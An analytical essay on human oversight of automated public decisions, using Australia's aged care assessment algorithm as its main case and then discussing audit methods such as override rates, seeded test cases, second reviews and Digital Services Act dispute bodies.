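Critics object that the algorithm can give everyone with the same condition the same wrong level. The clearest example is motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued that the system was harming people with the disease. In early June 2026 the government gave them their own priority pathway, in effect accepting that the tool had misjudged their urgency. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe", and some assessors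 resigned because they did not want to pass on results they thought harmful.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, collected more than 150 examples of people it says received the wrong result, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have an interest in higher funding, and the examples cannot show how common mistakes are, but the department still has many cases to explain.

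Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that the error rates of the 11 clinical tests compound when an assessment combines them. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of the people who took them all (0.95¹¹). Few people take every test, so this figure greatly overstates the problem. In the 2023 trial, assessors used the incontinence and depression scales with fewer than 3% of people. A wrong score on one test also need not change the funding level. The more serious weakness is that nobody has published a comparison of the final levels with what people turned out to need.

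In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners also warned that patterns in data can produce unequal results even when a tool does not use age or another protected characteristic. The department's papers give some reason for concern about Indigenous applicants. In the first half of the trial, assessors rarely used any of the cognition tests, including one designed for Indigenous people, so the data from those months contain little information about cognition. The department nevertheless decided not to let assessors override results for First Nations people, and told them to consider culturally appropriate tests instead.

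The department has also blamed wrong results on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this "missed the point". The department must sometimes be right, since a tired assessor can easily tick the wrong box. But this is also the shift of blame that Green warned about, because assessors are held responsible for a result they can change only by changing their answers. An assessor who disagrees with the algorithm therefore has a reason to skew the answers until it produces the level they think is right.

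### What the review figures show

By the time of the Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, the department had registered around 800 requests for internal review since November. It had finalised 181 of them and changed 24 decisions. Requests later reached 989 in a little over seven months. There were 170 in the whole of 2024-25 under the previous system, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold.

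The department had finalised 606 requests by early June, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override*. The article cites no parliamentary record for the breakdown, and the outcomes it lists add up to only 541.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
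| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers decided 224 of these cases on the merits (92 + 132) and changed 132 of them, or 59%. This share is high, but it doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have some reason to think the decision is wrong, so their cases will contain more mistakes than average. Some changes may also have corrected an assessor's error or taken account of new information. Others may not have concerned the funding level at all, because the department's count covers requests about assessment organisations' decisions generally.

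The 59% could also leave out some of the algorithm's mistakes. Internal reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules as delegates. If the assessor recorded that a man walks unaided when he uses a frame, they can correct the answer and run the algorithm again. But if every answer was right and the algorithm gave too little weight to his falls, they would probably have to affirm the decision.

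Many people assigned the wrong level never ask for a review. They have 28 days from receiving the decision to request one, and the review can take up to 90 days. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that some families were reluctant to apply because they feared being given a lower level. Fear and unfamiliar procedures would keep the rate of reviews low even if the tool didn't work, but the government has cited the low rate as evidence that it does.

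By a rough calculation, such a system might correct only a small share of wrong decisions. At the pace of early 2026, the department would receive about 1,700 review requests a year. If it changed the outcome of 22% of them, it would correct about 370 decisions. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25. If 2% of a similar number produced the wrong level, 4,000 people a year would be affected, and reviews would help fewer than one in ten of them.

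### What the Ombudsman investigated

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026, reports differed on what it covered. HelloCare and MND Australia understood that the office was examining complaints but not the algorithm. A week later, the Human Rights Commission welcomed an investigation into the use of the tool.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026, as described in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), looked beyond individual complaints to how the department ran the assessment system, and found that the department had administered it unreasonably. But the critics had been right that the investigation had an important limit, since the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

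The report found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results, and said that the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the department could have opened the algorithm to outsiders but published information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman was not yet sure that experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

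The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The finding is fair for the first recommendation, which covered plain explanations and open algorithms. It seems harsh for the second, which called for a body to audit automated decisions across government, because one department could hardly have set that up.

### Four attempts at a remedy

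The government's first general fix, in June 2026, let assessors correct genuine errors in a completed assessment. If a second assessment produced a different level, the assessor's manager would choose the more appropriate of the two. The 29 June manual added guidance for delegates on returning an assessment to the assessor for amendment. HelloCare wrote that people had previously needed a formal review to correct even a simple mistake. The department's 2025 papers do mention a correction procedure, available for 42 days after a decision, but it may have covered only the approval record, not the answers behind it.

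The Senate went much further on 2 July, when it passed a bill co-sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock. Only the governing Labor party voted against it. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a reassessment. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) presented the bill as protecting assessors' professional discretion.

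That morning, aged care minister Sam Rae promised an alternative in which delegates could escalate a case to the System Governor, the secretary of the department, who could then exercise discretion over the result. Rae expected this to help a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs" (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

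Rae also said the Senate's bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add around five months to waiting times, figures that Egan calls unsubstantiated. They are hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails only a few people, unless he expected assessors to override many sound results. The warning about delay is stronger, since about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025. But most of the delay would presumably come from reassessing people whose cases were already closed, because an assessor who has just spent three hours with someone needs only a few more minutes to record a different level.

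The Ombudsman's recommendation falls between the two proposals. It would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

| Remedy | Who could act | Could they depart from the algorithm? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
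| Correction of errors | Assessor, then manager | No, the manager can only choose between two of its results | In use since June 2026 |
| Senate bill | Qualified assessor | Yes, if it understated need or priority | Passed the Senate only |
| Escalation | Department secretary | Yes, as the minister described it | Expected in January 2027 |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegate | Yes, on clinical grounds or in the person's interests | "Noted" by the department |

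The bill must also pass the lower house, where the government has a large majority. In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

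### Who would hear an escalated case

The government now describes its promised route as a review for "exceptional circumstances". The route has not opened, so there are no results yet, and the government has not announced a panel to hear these cases. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the idea of escalation but said that appeals and the role of independent advocates still needed clarification.

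The secretary will presumably delegate the work. If delegates escalated 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the resulting 2,000 cases would be far too many for the head of a large department to read. A panel made up of a geriatrician, an experienced assessor and someone able to test the algorithm would be sensible. At the two hours per case assumed earlier, it would need two and a half full-time posts. Without a panel, the cases will probably go to officials who answer to the person responsible for the tool.

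The threshold for treating a case as exceptional matters as much as who reviews it. If officials counted only obvious mistakes, the route could help a man with motor neurone disease whose level fell as he got worse. It might do nothing for the woman whose daughter is moving abroad, because her level would look reasonable to anyone who saw only the structured answers. The assessor who visited her at home would know it was wrong, but would have to persuade a delegate to escalate the case and then a reviewer who had never met her to change the level.

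### Judgement before the decision

Later review has been a poor substitute for the assessor's judgement, partly because a person who needs help to wash and eat cannot easily wait 90 days for that help. An assessor's override would take effect with the first decision, so it would also benefit the people least able to complain.

The ban has also deprived the department of information. Officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. When staff can override a tool, a cluster of overrides for one disease is an early sign of a problem. Here, much of the warning came instead from patients' groups, the press and senators.

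The government could have kept most of the consistency it wanted without banning overrides. It could have let assessors change a level by one step if they gave written reasons, and had a panel check a sample of the changes for generous or careless assessors. At the least, it could have asked assessors to record their own choice of level before they saw the algorithm's. That would have left every result and the budget unchanged, and after a few months the department would have known where its assessors and its algorithm disagreed.

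## How compliance with oversight requirements is assessed

To find out whether oversight works, an assessor has to check separately whether the oversight body exists with the powers it needs, whether it follows its procedures, and whether it catches errors. A count of how often officials challenged Australia's aged care algorithm, for example, would have been useful, but it would not have shown whether they challenged the right results.

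A committee can do well on the first two and badly on the third. For example, it may have the power to overturn any benefit refusal, meet weekly and record its reasons, but still uphold most of the wrong refusals it reviews.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Who can demand it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist, with its powers? | Legal mandate, appointments, budget, working access to the logs and the off switch | Data protection and AI Act authorities, courts, often the public |
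| Does it follow its procedures? | Case logs, time stamps, workloads, written reasons | Data protection and AI Act authorities, courts, auditors |
| Does it catch errors? | Tests with known answers, second reviews of a sample | Nobody has a clear right to a test |

Data protection authorities can order an organisation to hand over information and can inspect its premises. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to cooperate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act, once those duties apply. But these powers mostly cover records that already exist. No EU law clearly entitles an outsider to have the reviewers tested, so an authority that never measures how many errors its committee catches has no unfavourable results to disclose.

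Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes in assessing compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has learned about automation bias and that the system has a stop button, or researchers can run an empirical test in which they watch overseers at work and count how many wrong outputs they notice. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that does not work. An empirical test requires people trained in psychology or a similar field, and its results may not carry over to another authority and may become outdated after a software update or a change of staff.

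Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. This is probably too lenient for high-risk decisions, because it would not trigger a test in the worst case, where a committee meets every item on the checklist but misses most errors.

### Finding the systems first

Assessors cannot check the oversight of a system they don't know exists. In Australia, only 4 of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed doing so. This suggests that the problem is common, but the figure should be interpreted with caution.

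In October 2025, the federal information commissioner's office (OAIC) checked what an ordinary person could find on the agencies' websites with fairly simple searches. Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, and OAIC found outside evidence of automation at only a couple of the others. Because legal authority to automate does not prove that an agency does so, the disclosure rate among agencies that automate could be anywhere from 17% (four of 23) to 67% (four of six). Asking the agencies what they used, which OAIC did not do, would have narrowed this range considerably.

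The four agencies that disclosed using automation were the tax office, the benefits agency Services Australia, the veterans' department and the health department, which runs the aged care algorithm. OAIC found that none explained clearly how it used automation. None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on automation, though one mentioned a governance policy that OAIC could not find on the agency's website.

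One regulator had published a statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. OAIC then found evidence elsewhere that a program calculated fees in the regulator's online portal. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. But someone who read the statement could easily conclude that people made all the regulator's decisions, and so not ask who checked the fees.

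### The European checklist

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions, is probably the most detailed list of what good oversight looks like. Part of it covers any system whose output may affect people. The rest applies where operators can suspend the system or disregard its decisions, as a review committee could.

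| Feature | What EDPS looks for | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | A formal way to halt the whole system without reprisal | Nobody dares to use it |
| Workload | A maximum quota for each shift, with no other tasks alongside | The quota allows five minutes a file |
| Second reviewer | More than one person independently checks decisions with serious effects | Both see the same misleading screen |
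| Overrides | A record and analysis of every one | Errors that nobody noticed leave no entry |
| Log samples | A set share, such as 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes | The sample contains too few files |
| Planted anomalies | Regular tests of accuracy and speed | The planted errors are easier than real ones |

For the first row, an auditor should check both the written rule and who would handle applications while the system was stopped. A committee will hesitate to stop the system if doing so would create a large backlog.

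A fixed percentage is a poor way to set sample size because the precision of the result depends mostly on the number of files read. For an authority that makes 200,000 automated decisions a year, 10% is 20,000 files, which at 40 minutes each would take more than 13,000 hours to read, or over eight full-time posts. For an authority that makes 300 decisions, 10% is 30 files. If 15 of the 300 decisions were wrong, there would be about a 20% chance that the sample contained none of them. The EDPS offers 10% only as an example, and a small authority should read a larger share.

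The EDPS item on disagreements between overseers would also need changing for a committee. It calls for a documented way to settle them, with escalation to senior management where necessary. That is reasonable for a team of operators, but in a committee that is supposed to be independent of management, it would let the department decide exactly the cases in which a member had found something wrong.

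The EDPS also asks institutions to reconsider the oversight procedure whenever they update the system, since a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. For example, a committee that has learned to distrust the program's handling of pensions may keep checking pensions after an update has fixed that problem and introduced an error elsewhere.

EDPS warns that the checklist is for self-assessment and "is not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". Neither a full set of ticks nor a blank box proves whether an institution has obeyed the law. EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its owners have fixed it. This point is useful because an authority could otherwise cite a busy committee as a sign of good oversight when the system was bad.

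### The British toolkit and the Dutch guidance

*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, overlaps considerably with the European checklist. The ICO expects a log of overrides with reasons, a manageable caseload, and independent reviewers who can influence senior managers. It also expects job descriptions and reporting lines to reflect that independence, and an auditor can inspect both.

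The ICO's most useful addition is a test plan. The organisation should write down how it will choose its sample, the sample's size, its target accuracy and how far short of that target it can fall. Langer and colleagues point out that when audits rely on explanations given afterwards, almost any arrangement can be defended as the best one possible. A test plan makes this harder, because an authority that has committed to catching 80% of errors cannot easily call 55% a success. It can still choose a low target, though, because the ICO does not set one.

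Because human reviewers can also make mistakes, the ICO expects a way to review their decisions again, for example after discovering "one rogue human reviewer". If that person misread the same rule in 500 cases, the authority can find those cases only if the log records who decided each one. The ICO's toolkit needs some updating because it still cites the UK's old Article 22.

The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft of March 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), favours questions over requirements. It is explicitly not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. It suggests sitting beside a reviewer as they work and noting what appears on the screen and how long each case takes. It also suggests having reviewers decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with that output.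 An authority can also mix some randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue is suspicious.

Auditors who follow these suggestions test the reviewer's actual working conditions. The written procedure in the Polish job centres allowed counsellors to change any profile, but an auditor who spent an hour at a counsellor's desk would also have seen the five-minute interviews and the warning on the screen.

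The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that monitoring reviewers can discourage them from questioning an algorithm openly. This is a problem for recommendations to log overrides, as the Polish job centres showed. It would help to record agreement in as much detail as disagreement, to keep individual results from line managers, and to give names to an outside auditor only when a pattern needs explaining.

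Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the final guidance in July 2025 and presented it as practical help for organisations in its press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance still includes override rates among its monitoring measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The March draft recommended them only as a starting point for further investigation, which is about the most they can be used for.

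### Standards that are still drafts

A technical standard could make these expectations more definite. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised for the AI Act, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission has not yet recognised a standard on human oversight.

The closest document to a standard for assessing human oversight is prEN 18229-3, a draft dedicated to the subject. DIN, Germany's standards body, published an English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In December 2025, guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight.

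The table of contents published by DIN lists sections on retrospective review, overload, testing for automation bias, and functions that let people disregard, override or reverse an output. For remote biometric identification, the draft also covers the reviewers' independence and competence. The section on automation bias could matter a lot if it sets a result for providers to aim for.

The standard may not help much in assessing the committee itself. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists its main intended users as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which includes a ministry that builds its own system. A ministry that buys a system will learn what the software should let its reviewers do, but the ministry determines whether they have enough time and authority.

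ISO/IEC is also developing an international standard for organisations of all types, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft was open for comments until 16 February 2026. Because it offers guidance, an authority could follow it loosely and still claim to have used it.

Auditors will also depend on standards for logs. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international logging standard had reached its final draft and its European counterpart the enquiry stage. The related standard, CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), is further along. Its approval vote closed on 11 June, but its catalogue entry still marks it as not harmonised, so it does not yet carry the legal presumption of conformity. The first high-risk duties are due in December 2027, which leaves time to finish all of these standards,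 but authorities that buy systems before then will have to write their own requirements into the contracts.

### What a log can prove

Logs are good evidence of whether a committee follows its procedures. They can show that it received 4,000 files, that two members opened each one and that nobody exceeded the daily quota. It is much harder to prove from a log that a reviewer relied too heavily on the computer.

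Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision will rarely be enough to establish a bias, because psychologists normally need many observations. A reviewer who upheld the Spanish widow's refusal may have deferred to the program, or may have read the file carefully and made an honest mistake. Running an experiment afterwards to find out would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records, including time stamps.

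Time stamps are most convincing when the review time is extreme. A reviewer who approves a 40-page file eight seconds after opening it cannot have read it. If the file was open for 20 minutes, the reviewer may have been reading it or doing something else. Across hundreds of cases, though, an auditor could check whether the reviewer spends longer on complicated files than on simple ones, as someone who reads them usually would.

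The AI Act also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't prove compliance just by pointing to a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone must assess whether the warning worked. Their reading seems better, but no court has yet adopted it.

### Why the override rate misleads

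The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. It is popular largely because it is easy to calculate from a log. The detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, is far more useful, but calculating it requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and change 50. Only 20 of the decisions they change were wrong. The other 30 were correct until the reviewers changed them. The reviewers also miss 30 wrong decisions, so 60 are wrong after the review. The override rate and the original error rate are both 5%, so a manager who compared only those two rates might conclude that the reviewers had found all the errors.

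| Reviewers | Decisions changed | Wrong ones among them | Override rate | Detection rate | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the example | 50 | 20 | 5% | 40% | 60 |
| A more accurate team | 50 | 45 | 5% | 90% | 10 |
| A team that acts only when certain | 25 | 25 | 2.5% | 50% | 25 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50 |

The first two teams have the same override rate, but the first leaves six times as many wrong decisions as the second, and more than there would be with no review. The third team's override rate is half the first team's, yet it leaves fewer than half as many wrong decisions.

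The override rate depends on the share of decisions that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong decisions that reviewers detect (*d*) and the share of sound decisions that reviewers wrongly change (*f*). It equals *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example this is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.0316, or 5%. Many other combinations give the same result, so an assessor cannot tell from the log which one applies.

A very low rate of changed decisions is informative if the authority has an independent estimate of the error rate, because reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the number of decisions they changed. Sudden changes in the rate are also informative. If it falls from 5% to 1% in the month after a new manager arrives, somebody should ask the reviewers why.

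The worst way to use the override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change, is as a target. Reviewers who must change 5% of decisions can meet that quota, probably by changing borderline cases in which either decision would be acceptable, and the errors that are hard to spot will remain.

### Designing a seeded test

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers notice the error. The EDPS, the ICO and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens all mention some form of this, though the ICO calls its version mystery shopping and lists it only as an option.

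1. An outside body, such as the national audit office, collects closed files in which the right answer is now known, for example because the claimant won in court.
2. It changes the names and other identifying details, and keeps the answers to itself.
3. It adds these files to the committee's normal workload, along with some in which the program's decision was sound. The software blocks any letter or payment from resulting.
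4. It counts how many wrong decisions the committee catches and how many sound ones it changes.
5. It shows the members afterwards what they missed, and lets them dispute the marking.

The error-free files are necessary because a committee could otherwise catch every planted error by objecting to everything. The last step matters because the answer key may also contain mistakes. If the audit office has misread a rule, the committee could lose marks for a correct answer.

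Even if the committee catches all 30 of 30 planted errors, it may still miss nearly one error in ten in general. If its true miss rate is *m* and each case is independent, the probability of catching all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *m* is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A committee with that miss rate would get a perfect score in one test out of 20, so a perfect score cannot rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

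| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate that remains possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a committee hears 4,000 appeals a year and 1,200 of them involve wrong decisions, a 9.5% miss rate would leave 114 people a year with a wrong result. If the committee catches only 27 of 30 wrong decisions in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 24%.

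If each case takes two hours of members' combined time, 30 planted errors take 60 hours, a small part of the workload. The 299 needed for a 1% limit would take 598 hours, more than a third of a full-time post. An authority could spread them over several years, but the result would then be an average across different members and versions of the program. About 60 planted errors a year seems a sensible compromise for most committees.

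The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Thirty wrong dates of birth would show only whether members notice wrong dates. A better set would include a missing pension, a misapplied rule and a case like those of the homeless job seekers in Poland, in which the decisive fact was never recorded in the file. But if the test has ten examples of each of three kinds of error, members could catch all ten of one kind and their true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 26%.

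People who search for something tend to miss more of it when it seldom appears. A test session in which a third of the files are wrong will therefore make a committee that normally finds one wrong file in 20 look better at catching errors than it is. Planting the test cases in the ordinary workload largely avoids this problem.

AESIA advises using deliberate errors to test officials only in test environments, because in a live system they could cause a real mistake. Its non-binding guide describes a "forced error" mode in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as a grant that does not fit a family's income. The official must notice the error, mark the output as wrong and enter the right amount. The EDPS is more permissive and accepts regular tests as long as they do not harm anyone or impair the operators' work.

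AESIA's caution makes sense if the test corrupts a real person's case, but much less so if the planted file belongs to nobody and the software prevents any consequences. Live tests have a considerable advantage because reviewers who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual. The authority should tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

### Learning from disagreement

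Planted errors test only for faults that someone has already thought of. A second independent review can sometimes reveal others, and the EDPS already recommends recording how often operators agree.

The agreement rate alone is nearly useless, because two reviewers who approve everything always agree. Comparing the errors they find is more informative, because the overlap can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 wrong decisions in a sample and another finds 25, with ten on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also caught half of all the errors in the sample, there are about 50. Together the reviewers found 35, so they missed about 15.

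The estimate depends on the reviewers being independent, and it will be too low if both tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. Their lists might then have 18 errors in common, and the formula would give a total of about 28. The authority would wrongly believe that it had found nearly all the errors. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the computer's recommendation.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

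All these measurements depend on someone being able to tell which decisions were wrong, and that is often impossible when the complaint is that a system is unfair.

Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example from earlier work by Langer and others. A provider promises that its software will select candidates from every minority group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's own standard. The employer may still think the choice was fair, and a judge applying EU discrimination law would look more at the context than at the percentage.

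Anyone grading this as a seeded case would have to decide which response counts as correct. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a difference of one person among 20 is weak evidence of bias. If the software had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A simple 80% rule treats the two cases alike, but a reviewer who let the first pass and investigated the second would be doing well.

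Langer and colleagues add that different definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. For a benefits program, one definition might require equal error rates for single mothers and married couples, and another might require that the same score mean the same risk for both. When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect program generally cannot meet both requirements, so a committee that follows one definition will fail a test based on the other.

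An authority can still give the committee two files, several weeks apart, that differ only in the claimant's sex or ethnic origin, and see whether the results match. It can check whether members notice a large difference between groups and ask for an explanation. It can also require the committee to choose its definition of fairness in advance and publish the reasons. Each of these measures can expose a careless or inconsistent committee, but none establishes that its decisions are fair.

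### Gaming and the checker's own checker

The main reason for letting an outside body set the test is that an authority that has to publish its detection rate will want a high one, and the easiest way to get it is to plant obvious errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps from their new reference numbers, and warn each other.

Overrides can also go unlogged when reviewers change the answers entered into the system instead of its result, as some Polish counsellors did. To detect this, the authority needs to keep each version of the answers and look for changes made just after someone has seen the result.

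The outside tester can fail too. EDPS recommends independent third-party audits that cover the operators as well as the software, but Laux's worry about auditors who want another contract applies here. A national audit office is safer because it usually reports to parliament. But it may know little about benefit law, so it would need advice from people with no connection to the program, such as former tribunal judges.

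Every auditor could have an auditor, so the checking has to stop somewhere, and publication is a reasonable place to stop. If the authority publishes the test design, the number of planted errors of each kind and the results, claimants' organisations and researchers can see whether the test was too easy. The authority should keep the test files themselves secret until it has finished using them.

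### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has an external system for approving and monitoring bodies that review decisions. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets people take some disputes about content and accounts, many of them over automated decisions, to independent bodies. These bodies cannot issue binding rulings, so they have less power than the committees discussed here, but the rules for assessing them are stricter than any that apply to a benefits panel.

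A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, certifies each body for up to five years. The body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and have the necessary expertise. It may not link its members' pay to the outcome of disputes. Each year it reports how many disputes it received, how they ended, how long they took on average and what difficulties it had. The coordinator publishes its own report every two years. It can withdraw the certificate if a body no longer meets the conditions.

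The reports have produced figures on how often platforms' decisions are reversed. Pingen, in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, summarises those the Commission released in February 2026. Dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Agence Europe dates those cases to the first half of 2025. By comparison, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them.

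The 52% is not an error rate, partly because people choose which decisions to dispute. Another reason is that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, often ruled for the user when a platform supplied no details about the case, according to the newspaper Dawn. If, for illustration, 30 of every 100 resolved disputes ended that way, an overall rate of 52% would include only 22 reversals among the 70 disputes that somebody had examined, or 31%. Ruling against a party that withholds evidence is sensible, but a report should count those rulings separately.

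Missing evidence can also prevent a ruling. In its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe said it had received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 fell within its scope. According to Dawn, the Centre received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about that platform. Tech Policy Press published a complaint that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide what reviewers need in the vast majority of account suspension cases. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission have been discussing common practices to fix this.

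The figures are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* notes that the bodies started at different times and report on different periods, and that one, RTR-GmbH, does not report how many final decisions it made. Even a single body's reports may overlap. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, including five months already covered by its first report, so adding the two totals would count some disputes twice.

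Most of this system could also work for a national regulator's review committee. An outside authority could certify the committee for a fixed period, require an annual report in a standard format, and withdraw the certificate if the regulator denied the committee the staff or evidence it needed. The report should state how often the regulator failed to supply a file. That figure would have revealed YouTube's conduct even if every ruling had gone against the user. But Article 21 does not require anyone to test whether a dispute body's rulings are right, so a committee that decides on benefits or licences should also have to pass a seeded test to renew its certificate.
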